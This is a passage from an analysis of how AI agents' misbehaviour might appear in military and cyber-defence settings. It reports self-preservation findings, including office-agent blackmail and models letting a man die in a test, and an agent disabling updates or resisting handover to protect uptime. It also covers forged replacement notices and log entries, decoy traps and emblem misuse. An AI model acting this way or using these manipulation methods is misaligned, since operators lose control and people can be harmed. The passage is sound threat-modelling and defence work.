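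Military agents would also receive notices of change more often than office agents do. Armed forces routinely give units new tasks, revise the rules on when they may use force, and transfer systems between crews or contractors. A notice of a changed mission would therefore be less unusual than in an office, and the agent would be less likely to treat it as a sign of a test.

But routine changes also give the operator more chances to discover a problem. An agent that resisted every retasking would fail in exercises, long before an adversary sent it a forged notice. The adversary needs a notice that the agent will believe but that differs enough from routine changes to provoke it. The notice would also have to look as if it came through the normal command channel, which is harder to fake if the operator follows the guidance and requires cryptographic signatures on authorized commands. The agencies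 also recommend comparing an agent's current objectives with an approved baseline, which could reveal that the agent had accepted a false change of mission.

Who can get text to an agent depends on the agent's job. A planning agent on a closed network might read only messages from its own side. To send it a replacement notice, an adversary would first have to compromise an account or a computer on that network, and could probably do more damage by using that access in other ways. But an agent that summarizes captured documents or foreign news has to read what the enemy writes.

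A cyber-defense agent reads text that an intruder may have written, because it inspects what intruders leave behind. *AgentLSD* (Golinelli, Drago and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a forged log entry that describes a problem as already fixed. The entry could end an investigation without telling the agent to stop. An intruder could also leave a notice about the agent's replacement in the log, though a log file would be a strange source for such news. For an intruder who only wants to stay hidden, the false report of a fix is more direct.

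The office-email results carry over only partly to other settings. The basic mechanism should be the same for any agent built on a language model. But blackmail requires a personal secret, which an agent guarding a network may never see. That agent may instead be able to lock out users or disconnect machines, and we can't infer from blackmail rates how readily it would do so.

An agent's goal could matter more than any concern for its own survival. The May guidance gives the example of an agent that disables security updates to avoid restarts because it has to maximize a system's uptime. Such an agent could treat a planned handover that takes the system offline as another interruption to prevent.

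Some military agents may not understand a replacement notice. *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025), an article from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war institute at the US military academy at West Point, discusses cyber-defense agents that learn by trial and error to prevent successful attacks. If such an agent processes only network measurements, it can't understand an English sentence about its retirement.

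The evidence is weakest for weapons. Anthropic's emergency-alert scenario, in which models could let a man die, was highly artificial and involved no weapon.

The sixth premise is nevertheless easier to meet in a military setting, because an enemy can benefit from very minor misbehavior. A company can usually tolerate an agent that stops work for ten minutes to ask questions. If the agent is defending a network during an attack, that delay may give the enemy enough time to succeed. An open, honest objection could have the same effect, even though it would count as fairly good behavior in most of the tests.

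### Deceiving hostile agents

Defenders can also plant false information for an attacker's agents to find. They have long used *honeytokens*, decoys such as fake passwords that no legitimate user needs, so any attempt to use one reveals an intruder. An agent that reads everything it finds may be especially likely to pick one up.

Golinelli and colleagues measured how such deception affects agents that solve web-security puzzles. In each puzzle, the agent had to break into a deliberately vulnerable website and recover a hidden string. They first tested six models on 11 unaltered puzzles, and the agents recovered 41 percent of the strings. They then gave the strongest models the same puzzles with traps added, such as a note pointing to a fake administrator page, but left the real solution working.

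Agents that solved a puzzle despite a trap typically needed 20 more turns and about 2,000 more tokens of reasoning. Traps barely changed the success rate for some combinations of model and puzzle, while others went from success to complete failure. One of the two most damaging types of trap tried to replace the agent's objective, so false facts were not the only cause of the harm.

These agents were harmless puzzle solvers, and nobody had warned them about traps. An attacker could tell an agent to expect deception, which might reduce the effect. But a defender can benefit without defeating an intruding agent, because twenty extra turns give the defender more time to notice it, and each decoy it touches may raise an alarm.

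A defender could send a hostile agent a staged replacement notice, hoping to turn it against its own operator. This looks like a poor tactic because the defender knows little about the agent's instructions or permissions, and the agent is already inside the defender's network. If the notice provokes the agent, the easiest things for it to damage are the defender's. Decoys avoid this problem because they waste the agent's time or expose it without relying on how it reacts to a threat.

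The law of war limits what a military decoy may imitate. The Lieber Institute article warns that a cyber-defense agent could learn by itself to disguise its network as the Red Cross's, because attackers who respect the law would then leave it alone. The article argues that the disguise would break the ban on misusing protected emblems even if no operator intended it, and even if it deceived only another AI.

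The law is less settled on *perfidy*, which includes killing, injuring or capturing an enemy after inviting their confidence that the law protects them. Some lawyers argue that only a human's confidence counts, so the rule would not cover deceiving a machine. The ban on misusing protected emblems wouldn't apply to a staged notice that only claimed an enemy agent was about to be replaced, because the notice would use no such emblem.
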